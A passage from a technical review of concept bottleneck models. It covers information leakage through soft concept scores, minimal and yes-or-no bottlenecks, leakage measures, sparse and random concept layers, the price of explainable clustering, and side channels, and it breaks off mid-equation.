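| xNCD | 92.63% | 76.45% |
| UNO | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| ComEx | 93.8% | 75.6% |
| Semantic-guided discovery | 94.3% | 79.5% |

xNCD is 0.8 points behind UNO on CIFAR-10 and about 3 points ahead on CIFAR-100. The deficit is too small to mean much. When the team behind *Divide and Conquer* retrained UNO for their own comparison, it scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10, which is below xNCD.

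xNCD's lead over UNO on CIFAR-100 is larger, but it is weak evidence that a smaller hypothesis class helps. xNCD learns its concept layer from CLIP, which was trained on a great many captioned images, and UNO has no such source of knowledge. Uddin and colleagues also generated their concepts by asking a language model about the features of "each category", which may include the new categories.

Ordinary changes to training can have effects at least as large. Fini and colleagues released a second version of UNO with better image augmentation, longer training and a bug fix. These changes raised accuracy on the 20 new CIFAR-100 categories from 85.0% to 90.6%, without any concepts, when the model had to choose only among those categories. xNCD scored 84.10% in the same kind of test. Uddin and colleagues note that this is higher than its 79.25% on the 80 known categories and suggest that the bottleneck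 encourages coherent groups. A simpler explanation is that choosing among 20 categories is easier than choosing among 80.

The most relevant comparison is within xNCD itself. Uddin and colleagues report that removing the concept layer and working directly with the features improves accuracy by 1–2%, though they give no table and don't name the datasets. The gain is probably real, since results varied by only about half a point between their runs. Rank can't explain it, because K exceeds C throughout. Lost feature directions could explain it if the encoder and W_c were frozen during discovery. But removing the layer also removes what it learned from CLIP and changes how the rest of the network trains, and either could affect accuracy.

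They also compared three concept vocabularies on the birds, this time telling the model whether each image was from a known or a new species. Accuracy was 64.48% with 312 concepts from experts, 63.12% with 369 generated by a language model, and 67.88% with a combined set of 671. They say this confirms that restricting the hypothesis class and losing accuracy are "directly coupled".

The counts are from before xNCD discards concepts that match CLIP poorly, which reduced the combined set to 453. If the same share of the two smaller sets survived, they kept about 210 and 250 concepts. Both exceed the 199 needed for 200 species, so the rank argument would exclude nothing for any of the three sets. Something besides the number of concepts also matters, since the smaller expert set did better than the larger generated one.

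If the encoder and W_c were frozen, the combined vocabulary would give the heads more feature directions to use, and the result would be consistent with the row space of W_c limiting what the heads can learn. It would be equally consistent with the extra concepts giving the model more useful information from CLIP. Training the model twice with each vocabulary, once with W_c frozen and once with it trainable, would help distinguish the two explanations.

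## Do real-valued concept scores restrict the model?

A real-valued score can give the head more information than whether a concept is present, even when every concept prediction is correct. Suppose an encoder for the invented birds gives 0.99 for each property a bird has and 0.01 for each it lacks, with one exception. Among the 250 birds with both properties, it scores "striped wings" at 0.99 for species A but 0.80 for species B.

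| Birds | Yellow bill | Striped wings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of species A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 100 of species B with both properties | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| 500 of species B with one property | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.01 or 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 250 of species B with neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, all 2,000 concept predictions are correct. Exact concepts allow at most 90% accuracy, but a linear head that predicts species A when the sum of the scores exceeds 1.9 makes no errors. The encoder can detect tail length in the photograph and passes it to the head through the difference between 0.99 and 0.80, which is known as leakage. Someone reading the scores would probably take 0.80 for slight doubt about the stripes, and if they intervened and raised it to 0.99, the head would change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

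Joint training rewards this encoding. The usual loss for a yes-or-no label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Lowering the score from 0.99 to 0.80 for 100 birds adds about 0.021 to the concept loss, summed over the two concepts and averaged over all the birds. With exact concepts, the best possible task loss is 0.168, because the head must give every bird in the mixed group the same probability of being species A, which is best set at 60%. With the leak, a head with large enough weights can bring the task loss close to zero. The leak therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 7.9, and Koh and colleagues used values of 1 and 0.01.

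A smaller leak adds even less to the concept loss. Scoring the 100 birds at 0.98 adds only 0.001, and larger weights in the head can make up for the narrower gap. In principle, no finite λ removes the incentive to leak, though short training runs and penalties on large weights may do so in practice.

### What correct concept predictions rule out

One real-valued score can distinguish any number of classes while always predicting its concept correctly. With 200 species, an encoder could give each species one value between 0.5 and 1 for when the concept is present and another between 0 and 0.5 for when it is absent. If the encoder is flexible enough to recognise the species and the head is flexible enough to distinguish the values, perfect concept accuracy does not limit which labels the model can predict.

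A linear head can do almost as much when there are two classes. With two concepts, the four cells are the quarters of a square, and the head's boundary is a straight line that can cross at most three of them. In each cell the line crosses, the encoder can put each bird on whichever side gives the right label. The head therefore excludes only rules that use both labels in every cell. The same holds for K concepts, where a flat boundary can cross all but one of the 2^K cells. With dozens of concepts, most cells are empty, so the boundary can miss one of those and the head excludes no labeling of the birds.

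With real-valued scores, a linear head can even compute exclusive-or. The encoder can score birds with exactly one of two properties at 0.9 for the property they have and 0.4 for the other, birds with both at 0.55 and 0.55, and birds with neither at 0.1 and 0.1. The scores sum to 1.3, 1.1 and 0.2, so a threshold of 1.2 picks out the birds with exactly one property.

### The discovery of leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in models trained to grade the knee X-rays using only one of the ten clinical concepts. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of that concept. If the bottleneck passed on only that concept, the model should do about as well as the oracle.

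The jointly trained models did far better than the oracle. Their root-mean-square errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while the oracle's ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a score meant to describe one property was nearly as useful as ten scores. The errors of sequential models (0.56 to 0.76) and independent models (0.58 to 0.79) were much closer to the oracle's. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended.

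Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores also leak information under sequential training. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but they removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false. A head that received the true concept values had 50% accuracy, no better than chance. A head trained on the encoder's probabilities reached 69%.

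The encoder never received an odd-or-even label, but its scores still varied from image to image. The score for "four" correlated strongly with the main direction in which the images differ, and an image's position along that direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The head learned to use whatever part of this variation the scores retained.

How much extra information the concept scores carry depends on engineering details unrelated to the concepts. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, each point had two features and belonged to one of three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 95.9% with the encoder's raw outputs, but 89.5% when a sigmoid function limited them to the range from 0 to 1.

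Joint training can also make the scores for the named concepts carry information about a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers, labeled each example yes when at least two were positive, and supplied only the signs of the first two as concepts. Exact concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, because the two signs determine the label only when they agree. The jointly trained models exceeded 90% for every λ tested up to 0.1, and each of the two scores partly predicted the sign of the third number.

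### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Almudévar and colleagues trace all this to a gap in the training objective, which they describe using mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) measures the same for someone who already knows C. If Z_j is the score of concept j and C_j is the concept's true value, the concept loss increases I(Z_j; C_j). This makes the score sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information about C_j. A minimal score would keep nothing else, but the usual losses don't require that. The "striped wings" score above is sufficient, since it exceeds 0.5 for exactly the birds with stripes, but it isn't minimal, because it takes two values among those birds.

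Their condition for a real bottleneck is

I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0

The distribution of a concept's score may depend on the photograph only through the concept's value. Once we know whether a bird has striped wings, for example, the score must add no information about the photograph. If every score meets this condition and the random noise in the scores is independent, the head can do no better than with exact concepts.

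A minimal concept bottleneck model adds a third term to the loss, with a weight γ:

task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ_j (z_j − t(c_j))²

Here β has the same role as λ, and t(c_j) is a target that depends only on the true concept value, 3 for yes and −3 for no. The new term pulls the scores of all striped birds towards the same number. Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which makes it harder to leak information through tiny differences. If two equally common groups differ by 0.1 in one score, the best guess of the group from that noisy score is right only 52% of the time, however large the head's weights are.

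They tested the method on tasks with some relevant concepts left out. Two of the datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, contain images of simple objects, and the task was to predict an object's shape from properties such as its colour and size. In the table, leakage is the share of uncertainty about the omitted factors that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. "Minimal" is the version with the largest γ.

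| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds and stayed at 100% on the first two datasets. Most of the ordinary models' accuracy on those two datasets therefore came from information outside the concepts. Their scores even contained information useless for the task, such as the object's orientation, which the penalty removed completely.

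The method is much less effective on photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 barely changed, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult for highly varied images. Even a small amount of leakage can be enough for high accuracy. With the smallest γ, leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because it shows that predictions depend less on hidden information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a leaky model reached 73.3% accuracy and an independently trained one 47.6%, although they predicted the concepts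 about equally well. But the leaky model had 500 unlabelled values alongside its 22 concepts, so this result supports side channels more than leakage through the concept scores themselves.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that compression reduced leakage and raised accuracy across six kinds of model. Its method penalises all the information the concept scores carry about the input while preserving what they carry about the label. This result conflicts with the table less than it seems to, because Almudévar and colleagues' smallest γ also gave slightly higher accuracy on the birds (78.3%). Mild compression may help where the concepts are nearly complete, even if strong compression hurts.

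### Yes-or-no and autoregressive models

A more direct remedy is to pass the head only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the labels. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them lowered accuracy to about 50%, as expected with irrelevant concepts.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) use random draws instead of rounding. They train the encoder and the head independently on the true concepts. To make a prediction, they draw 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the encoder's probabilities, apply the head to each set and average the results. This keeps the information about which concepts are uncertain.

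But averaging also lets differences between soft scores affect the prediction. Suppose the head gives species A a probability of 60% when both properties are present and zero otherwise. With the scores in the first table, the average probability of species A is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.6, or 59%, for a bird of species A, and 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.6, or 48%, for a bird of species B with both properties. The model would again label all 1,000 birds correctly. Training the encoder only on concept labels prevents this, because scoring the two species differently would not reduce its loss.

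Drawing each concept separately also ignores how concepts are related. If the encoder gives "yellow bill" and "black bill" 50% each, a quarter of the draws will have both and a quarter neither. Havasi and colleagues therefore propose an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in order, taking into account the values already drawn. After drawing "yellow bill", it can give "black bill" a very low probability.

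Their results on the bird photographs also let us compare the three training schemes. The last column gives the share of photographs for which the model predicted all 112 concepts correctly.

| Model | Species correct | All concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
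| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Yes-or-no | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Yes-or-no, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy by seven points but left concept accuracy unchanged, so checking only the concepts would not have revealed the change. At 0.01, the model almost never got all the concepts right, yet it still identified 82% of the birds.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because the yes-or-no models had a larger head than the soft ones and trained for 150 to 200 passes through the data instead of 60. The encoders of the independent soft model and the plain yes-or-no model minimise the same loss, so longer training is the most likely reason for the gap between 48.1% and 68.0%. On hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical. The autoregressive model was the most accurate there, at 48.5% against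 48.0% for the best soft model. Yes-or-no concepts therefore need not reduce accuracy when the concept set is complete, as it was in both datasets.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the label y beyond what the true concepts c give:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

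H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. For the birds, 0.243 bits remain on average when the true concepts are known. The leaky scores remove all of this remaining uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.243 bits.

Estimating these quantities on real data requires two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts alone and one that also receives the predicted concepts. Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on synthetic data in which they controlled how many input features influenced the scores without influencing the true concepts. The estimate generally fell as they reduced the number of these features. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results, while random forests often gave negative values, even though the true quantity can't be negative. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, leakage fell as λ rose. They had not yet tried the measure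 on real data.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two other published measures. For concept-task leakage, one subtracts the information that a concept's true value gives about the label from the information that its predicted value gives, then takes the average for all the concepts. Interconcept leakage is a similar difference for a pair of concepts: the information that their predicted values share, minus the information that their true values share. In the bird example, concept-task leakage is 0.059 bits for "striped wings" and zero for "yellow bill" before averaging. These are far below the 0.243 bits above because the striped-wings score carries much more information about the label when the bill colour is also known. Interconcept leakage is 0.118 bits because a striped-wings score of 0.80 occurs only in birds with yellow bills.

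In a single training run per design, concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic variant, and only 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well labels and concepts fit together. *Measuring What Matters* attributes this last result to the model predicting the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage in the internal representation instead and found that the same type of model had the most leakage on Shapes3D, at 47.1%. A low leakage value is therefore reassuring only if the prediction depends on the measured concept scores.

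### Restrictions in fact and in name

The architecture allows the same rules under independent, sequential and joint training, but the training method affects which rules the model is likely to learn. Independent training is the only one of the three in which neither the concept predictor nor the head learns to exploit a leak. The head still receives soft scores at test time, though, and Margeloiu and colleagues' independent models had slightly lower errors than the oracle on six of the ten concepts.

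| Design | Limited to 2^K cells by architecture? | What else limits leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact concepts | Yes | Nothing can leak |
| Predictions rounded to yes or no | Yes, but training can move the cells | Training the encoder on concept labels only |
| Yes-or-no draws, averaged | No | Independent training |
| Soft scores, independent | No | Neither part learns to use a leak |
| Soft scores, sequential | No | The encoder never receives task labels |
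| Soft scores, joint | No | The concept loss, weakly |
| Minimal bottleneck | No | The penalty, if γ is large enough |

Only the first two designs restrict the labels through their yes-or-no values. A soft bottleneck with a flexible, trainable encoder barely restricts which labels the model can predict, although a narrow one still limits the probabilities it can assign, as the rank argument showed. xNCD has a bottleneck of this kind if its encoder keeps training during discovery.

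## Does the bottleneck pull categories toward the named concepts?

Uddin and colleagues describe the partitions that xNCD learns as biased toward its named concepts. A linear bottleneck alone creates no such bias, because the head can undo any reversible mixing of the concept scores. For every invertible K by K matrix M,

A W_c = (A M⁻¹)(M W_c)

For any invertible matrix M, replacing the concept layer W_c with M W_c blends the concept scores, and replacing the head A with A M⁻¹ undoes the blending, so every logit stays the same. W_c and M W_c also have the same row space, so freezing the concept layer fixes a subspace of the features but not the axes within it.

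For example, M could replace the scores for "yellow bill" and "striped wings" with their sum and difference. On a graph with the yellow-bill score on the horizontal axis and the striped-wings score on the vertical axis, a vertical line at 0.5 divides birds by their yellow-bill score alone. A diagonal line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) divides them by the sum of both scores.

| Boundary | Weights on yellow bill and striped wings | Weights on their sum and difference |
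|---|---|---|
| Vertical: yellow bill above 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Diagonal: yellow bill plus striped wings above 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Each boundary depends on one score in one set of coordinates and two in the other, but a linear head can learn either boundary from either set.

Ordinary training doesn't favour the original features over any invertible mixture of them. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that the best-fitting linear head makes the same predictions from either, if the best fit is unique. Penalising large squared weights changes little, because the penalty stays the same when the mixture is a rotation. Fixing the axes requires something more, such as concept labels, yes-or-no thresholds or a sparse head.

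### Concept labels and alignment losses

A concept loss does depend on the axes. If the sum of the two scores replaced the yellow-bill score, a bird with striped wings and a black bill would get a high score for "yellow bill", and the loss would rise. An alignment loss that pulls scores toward CLIP's depends on the axes for the same reason.

But these losses act only on the concept layer. A head that receives two perfectly labelled scores can still draw the diagonal boundary. With labels, a reader therefore knows what each axis means, but the category boundaries need not align with the axes.

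Wrong labels can also set the wrong axes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows when this happens for a linear concept layer on frozen features. Random labelling errors average out during training, but errors that correlate with the features do not. For example, if a labelling model marks a boat as present whenever it detects water, training will make the "boat" score respond to water.

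The experiment used synthetic images of single objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture that together determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. The last column of the table shows results with the trained head replaced by the correct rule from true concepts to classes.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
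| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head learns to compensate for whatever the scores measure, much as A M⁻¹ compensates for M. The correct rule can't do this. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text queries, it does barely better than guessing (2.8%). This can happen even with a concept accuracy of 85%, probably because one wrong attribute is enough to give the wrong class.

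This was a hard test for Grounding DINO, which learned from natural photographs but had to label geometric shapes on white backgrounds. It does better on birds. Srivastava and colleagues, who use it to label concepts for their bottleneck model, VLG-CBM, found that it detected about 97% of the concepts human annotators marked as present, though about 28% of its detections were wrong.

Human labels have a similar problem when they describe a species instead of a photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels with the original annotations of each bird photograph. The two matched for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that matches the majority-vote labels much more often than that must be predicting some concepts that aren't visible, such as the leg colour of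 a bird whose legs are hidden. Training on these labels encourages the model to base its "leg colour" score on anything that identifies the species.

### Yes-or-no thresholds

If each score is rounded to yes or no before it reaches the head, category boundaries can lie only where a score crosses its threshold. With both thresholds at 0.5, the cells in the plot above are four squares with vertical and horizontal sides, and no head can recover the diagonal from the rounded values. Mixing the scores before rounding would generally produce different cells, but reordering them or rescaling them along with their thresholds would not.

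Thresholds tie the categories to the concept scores, but a trainable encoder can still change which inputs fall in each cell. Thresholds are therefore useful only with concept labels, which train the scores to match the named concepts.

### Sparse heads

A sparse head limits how many scores can affect each class. The vertical boundary in the table needs one nonzero weight on the original scores but two on their sum and difference. A model limited to one nonzero weight can therefore express this boundary only with the original scores. In the general formula given by Lachapelle and colleagues, mixing the features by an invertible matrix L changes the best weights from W to W L⁻¹. Multiplying by L⁻¹ can turn zeros into nonzero weights.

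But the diagonal boundary is sparser in the mixed coordinates, so sparsity favours whichever axes describe the categories most simply, and these may not be the named concepts. When the concept layer is frozen, as in Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free models, sparsity can't move its axes and only limits which boundaries the head can draw with them.

Lachapelle and colleagues also prove that sparsity can find the true axes without concept labels. In their setting, many tasks share one encoder, and each task has a linear head that may use no more features than the true rule for that task. With infinitely many tasks, the best encoder recovers the true underlying factors up to their order and scale. The most important conditions concern how the tasks differ:

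- For every factor, the tasks that don't use it must between them use all the others.
- Tasks that use the same factors must weight them in sufficiently varied ways. If every task that used bill colour and wing pattern gave them equal weight, their sum could serve as a single feature and make the heads sparser still.

In experiments on images of simple 3D objects, this approach recovered the factors well for some strengths of the sparsity penalty, even when the factors were strongly correlated. The theorem doesn't directly cover a bottleneck with 200 bird species, because it assumes infinitely many tasks. The recovered factors also have no names, so someone would still have to work out which one, if any, was "yellow bill".

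A sparse head does not usually make boundaries follow single concepts either. If each class uses five concepts, the boundary between two species depends on the difference between their logits, which can involve ten concepts.

### Random concept layers

If the axes don't matter to an unrestricted linear head, random axes should work about as well as meaningful ones. Srivastava and colleagues prove a version of this. Take any linear score computed directly from the features, w·φ(x) + b. Fill W_c with independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, then choose the linear head that best reproduces the score from the K random "concepts". Averaged over random layers, the expected squared error is

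at most λ_max (1 − K/d) ‖w‖² when K < d, and zero when K ≥ d

Here ‖w‖² is the squared length of w, and λ_max is the largest variance that the features have in any direction.

The proof starts from the fact that, with any frozen concept layer, the head can reproduce only the part of w in the row space of W_c. This space is a random K-dimensional subspace, with every orientation equally likely, so that part has on average a fraction K/d of the squared length of w. The missing part has average squared length (1 − K/d)‖w‖², and multiplying this by λ_max gives a bound on the average error it causes. When K = d, the random layer is almost certain to be invertible, so it acts as a mixing matrix M that the head can undo.

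With 512 features and 60 random concepts, the bound is still 88% of its value with no concepts. Classification accuracy can be much better than this suggests, because a prediction depends only on which logit is largest and real features don't fill all their dimensions evenly. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly.

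Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, tested 60 "concepts" made of random dictionary words on CIFAR-10, using 512 CLIP features. Accuracy was 89.20%, compared with 94.59% for a linear classifier on all 512 features. LaBo, which selects relevant concepts from phrases written by a language model, reached 90.93% with 60 concepts, less than two percentage points higher than the random words. Schmalwasser and colleagues similarly found that several trained concept layers were only marginally more accurate than random layers of the same size on CIFAR-100.

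High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that concept scores have their intended meanings. Saralajew and colleagues reached the same conclusion by measuring how well the concepts alone predict a bird's species. They trained classifiers on human annotations of each photograph, and the best identified 37.5% of the species correctly, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%.

They point out that this figure isn't a strict ceiling. Only one crowd worker annotated each image, with some errors, and a yes-or-no label leaves out the degrees of a property that a photograph can show. But when they restricted the network's features to small patches of the image, the species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. So much of the usual accuracy seems to depend on evidence spread across the whole image, even though many of the concepts describe a single body part.

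### Five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. They chose five because a person can easily check that many. The table compares a random concept layer, Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free method and VLG-CBM at five effective concepts. The bird dataset appears twice, once with features from CLIP and once with features from a network already trained to classify these birds.

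| Concept layer | CIFAR-10, CLIP | Birds, CLIP | Birds, bird-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55% | 25.37% | 68.91% |
| Label-free | 84.05% | 31.35% | 53.51% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 60.38% | 75.79% |

On CIFAR-10, the random layer had 1,024 scores, as many as CLIP has features, so an unrestricted head could have matched any linear classifier on those features. With a head limited to five weights per class, the random layer fell 21 points behind VLG-CBM. This is good evidence that the choice of axes matters when the head is sparse.

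The last column shows that the test can still fail. A random layer, whose scores had no meaning, beat the label-free method by 15 points. The network's features already separated the species, which probably made almost any direction useful. The sparse head could also select from 512 scores in the random layer, compared with 211 in Oikarinen and colleagues' bird model. With CLIP's more general features, the label-free method did slightly better than the random layer.

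A short list of a model's most important concepts can be misleading, because a rule that uses only those concepts may give a different answer from the full model. In a related experiment, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class and counted how many predictions on the bird dataset changed. The share was 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the limit of five. For methods trained without that limit, it was 49.21% for the label-free model, 81.40% for LaBo and 98.34% for LM4CV, which uses a small set of concepts with a dense head.

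Even a model that uses five concepts per class may not use them with their named meanings. *Clarity* (2026) reports that modern bottleneck models designed for sparsity can reach high accuracy by deviating from the correct concept values. Tight limits on the number of concepts per class also reduce accuracy. Every method compared in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) became more accurate when each class could use more concepts.

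### Hierarchical bottlenecks

Wang and Paschke limit the concepts differently, by arranging the classes in a tree. They group classes with similar average CLIP image features and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. On CIFAR-10, the tree first separates animals from vehicles, then divides the animals further. A linear head at each branching point turns the local concept scores into probabilities for the branches below. A class's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor for that class.

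A prediction of "cat" therefore depends mainly on the concepts along one path. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the strongest concepts for one photograph of a cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the tree groups with the vehicles.

Wang and Paschke argue that this makes random concepts less useful. An ordinary bottleneck needs on the order of d random concepts to keep the classes linearly separable, while a tree with m branching points needs that many at each point, or about md in total. They compared the two designs on CIFAR-10 with 60 concepts and four branching points.

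| Design | Random concepts | Relevant concepts | Concepts used per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck (LaBo) | 89.20% | 90.93% | about 57 |
| Tree | 76.46% | 91.59% | about 7 |

With relevant concepts, the tree was as accurate as the ordinary bottleneck, but with random ones it was 13 points worse. As the argument predicts, this difference nearly disappeared when every branching point received as many random concepts as the whole ordinary model. Relevant concepts helped less on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories, where the tree reached 64.89% accuracy with random concepts and 70.79% with relevant ones.

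The tree prevents mixing animal concepts with vehicle concepts when the two belong to different branching points, but it doesn't fix the axes within a branching point. Each local head is linear and can use all the local concepts, so it can undo any invertible mixing of them.

### The cost of following single coordinates

Research on explainable clustering shows how much clustering quality is lost when categories must follow the axes exactly. k-medians clustering divides points into k groups, each with a centre, so that the total distance from points to their centres is as small as possible. It measures distance as the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, while k-means uses squared straight-line distance. The best groups often have diagonal boundaries that depend on every coordinate.

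In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) require the groups to come from a decision tree with k leaves, one per group. Each split compares one coordinate with a threshold, so the tree uses at most k − 1 coordinates. The "price of explainability" is the worst-case ratio, over all datasets, of the k-means or k-medians objective for the best such clustering to that for the best unrestricted one.

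Suppose 20 birds are described by ten yes-or-no concepts. Ten of the birds have one concept each, all different, and the other ten have all but one. The natural groups are the birds with few concepts and the birds with many. The first group's centre is a bird with no concepts, and the second's is a bird with all ten. Every bird is at distance 1 from its centre, so the distances add up to 20. A linear rule that counts concepts separates the groups perfectly.

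A threshold on any single concept puts one bird from each group on the wrong side. Each misplaced bird is at distance 9 from its new centre, so the total distance rises to 18 + 18 = 36, or 1.8 times the lowest possible total. For k-medians with two groups, the best threshold never gives more than twice the lowest possible total.

For more groups, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, give the best known bounds:

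| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| The price is at most | 1 + H_{k−1} | O(k ln ln k) |
| The price is at least | (1 − o(1)) ln k | Ω(k) |

H_{k−1} is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), o(1) is a term that approaches zero as k grows, and O and Ω omit constant factors. For 100 groups, the k-medians price is at most about 6.2. A simple procedure achieves this bound on average. It starts from a good unrestricted clustering and repeatedly chooses a random threshold from those that separate at least two of the clustering's remaining centres.

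In k-medians, the factor by which a tree increases the total distance from points to their centres grows with k, because the tree has to cut the data many times. Dasgupta and colleagues place k centres at random corners of a d-dimensional cube and surround each with d points that differ from it in one coordinate. Every threshold separates one point from its centre in each group in its branch, and each separated point ends up about d/2 from its new centre instead of 1 from its old one. A tree with k leaves needs at least log₂ k levels, so these distances add up to roughly half of log₂ k times the original total.

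The objective increases by a much larger factor for k-means because squaring the distances gives misplaced points more weight. *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) gives the lower bound of order k for this factor, using data on which any single cut multiplies the objective by that much. The small gap between the bounds remains open. *SpEx* (2025) and *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) both still give O(k ln ln k) as the upper bound.

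A linear bottleneck avoids this penalty because its head can draw diagonal boundaries, but for the same reason its categories need not follow the concepts. Gupta and colleagues note a similar trade-off in clustering. A small number of linear combinations of the coordinates, on the order of ln k, can preserve the cost of a clustering almost exactly, but the clustering is then no longer explainable.

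These are worst cases, and ordinary data can be much easier. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that the k-medians price is close to 1 when the groups are well separated and have few outlying points, even if there are many groups. Makarychev and Shan (2021) show in *Explainable k-means. Don't be greedy, plant bigger trees!* that the k-means price also falls, from about k to about log² k (ignoring smaller factors), if the tree can have slightly more than k leaves, say 10% more.

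## What do side channels restore, and at what price?

Sparse heads and decision trees keep categories close to the named concepts, but they often reduce accuracy. A side channel loosens that connection to improve accuracy. It gives the head information that the concept scores leave out, so a bird model could use tail length without having a concept for it.

### Free units and concept embeddings

The simplest side channel is a set of free units, which are numbers without concept labels that the encoder passes to the head alongside the concept scores. Models with free units are usually called hybrid or residual models.

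A few free units can remove the restriction entirely. With C classes, C − 1 differences between logits determine the probabilities. A flexible encoder can store these differences in C − 1 free units, and a linear head can copy them while giving every concept a weight of zero. For example, one free unit is enough to classify two species of bird.

In the concept embedding models of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the side channel is inside the concepts. For each concept, the encoder computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. A scoring function turns the two vectors into a probability p that the concept is present, and the head receives the mixture

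p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

A person intervenes by setting p to 1 or 0, which passes only one of the two vectors to the head. But both vectors still depend on the image, so even when p is correctly 1 for "striped wings", one coordinate of c⁺ can encode tail length, and the explanation shows only p.

Hybrid and concept embedding models were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than models with one number per concept. The largest gain was on an artificial task in which the label was whether two random vectors pointed the same way, while each concept compared only one of them with a reference vector. On the celebrity faces with six concepts, the concept embedding model was about 5 points more accurate than a network without concepts. The architecture can't explain an advantage over an unrestricted network, so the concept labels probably helped training.

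Interventions had little effect on the accuracy of the hybrid models but improved that of the concept embedding models considerably. This is partly because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced p with the true concept value a quarter of the time during training, which trained the head to respond to corrections. The same method did not help the hybrid models.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use a side channel in Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. A module just before the output layer splits the hidden state h into three parts:

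h = k + u + ε

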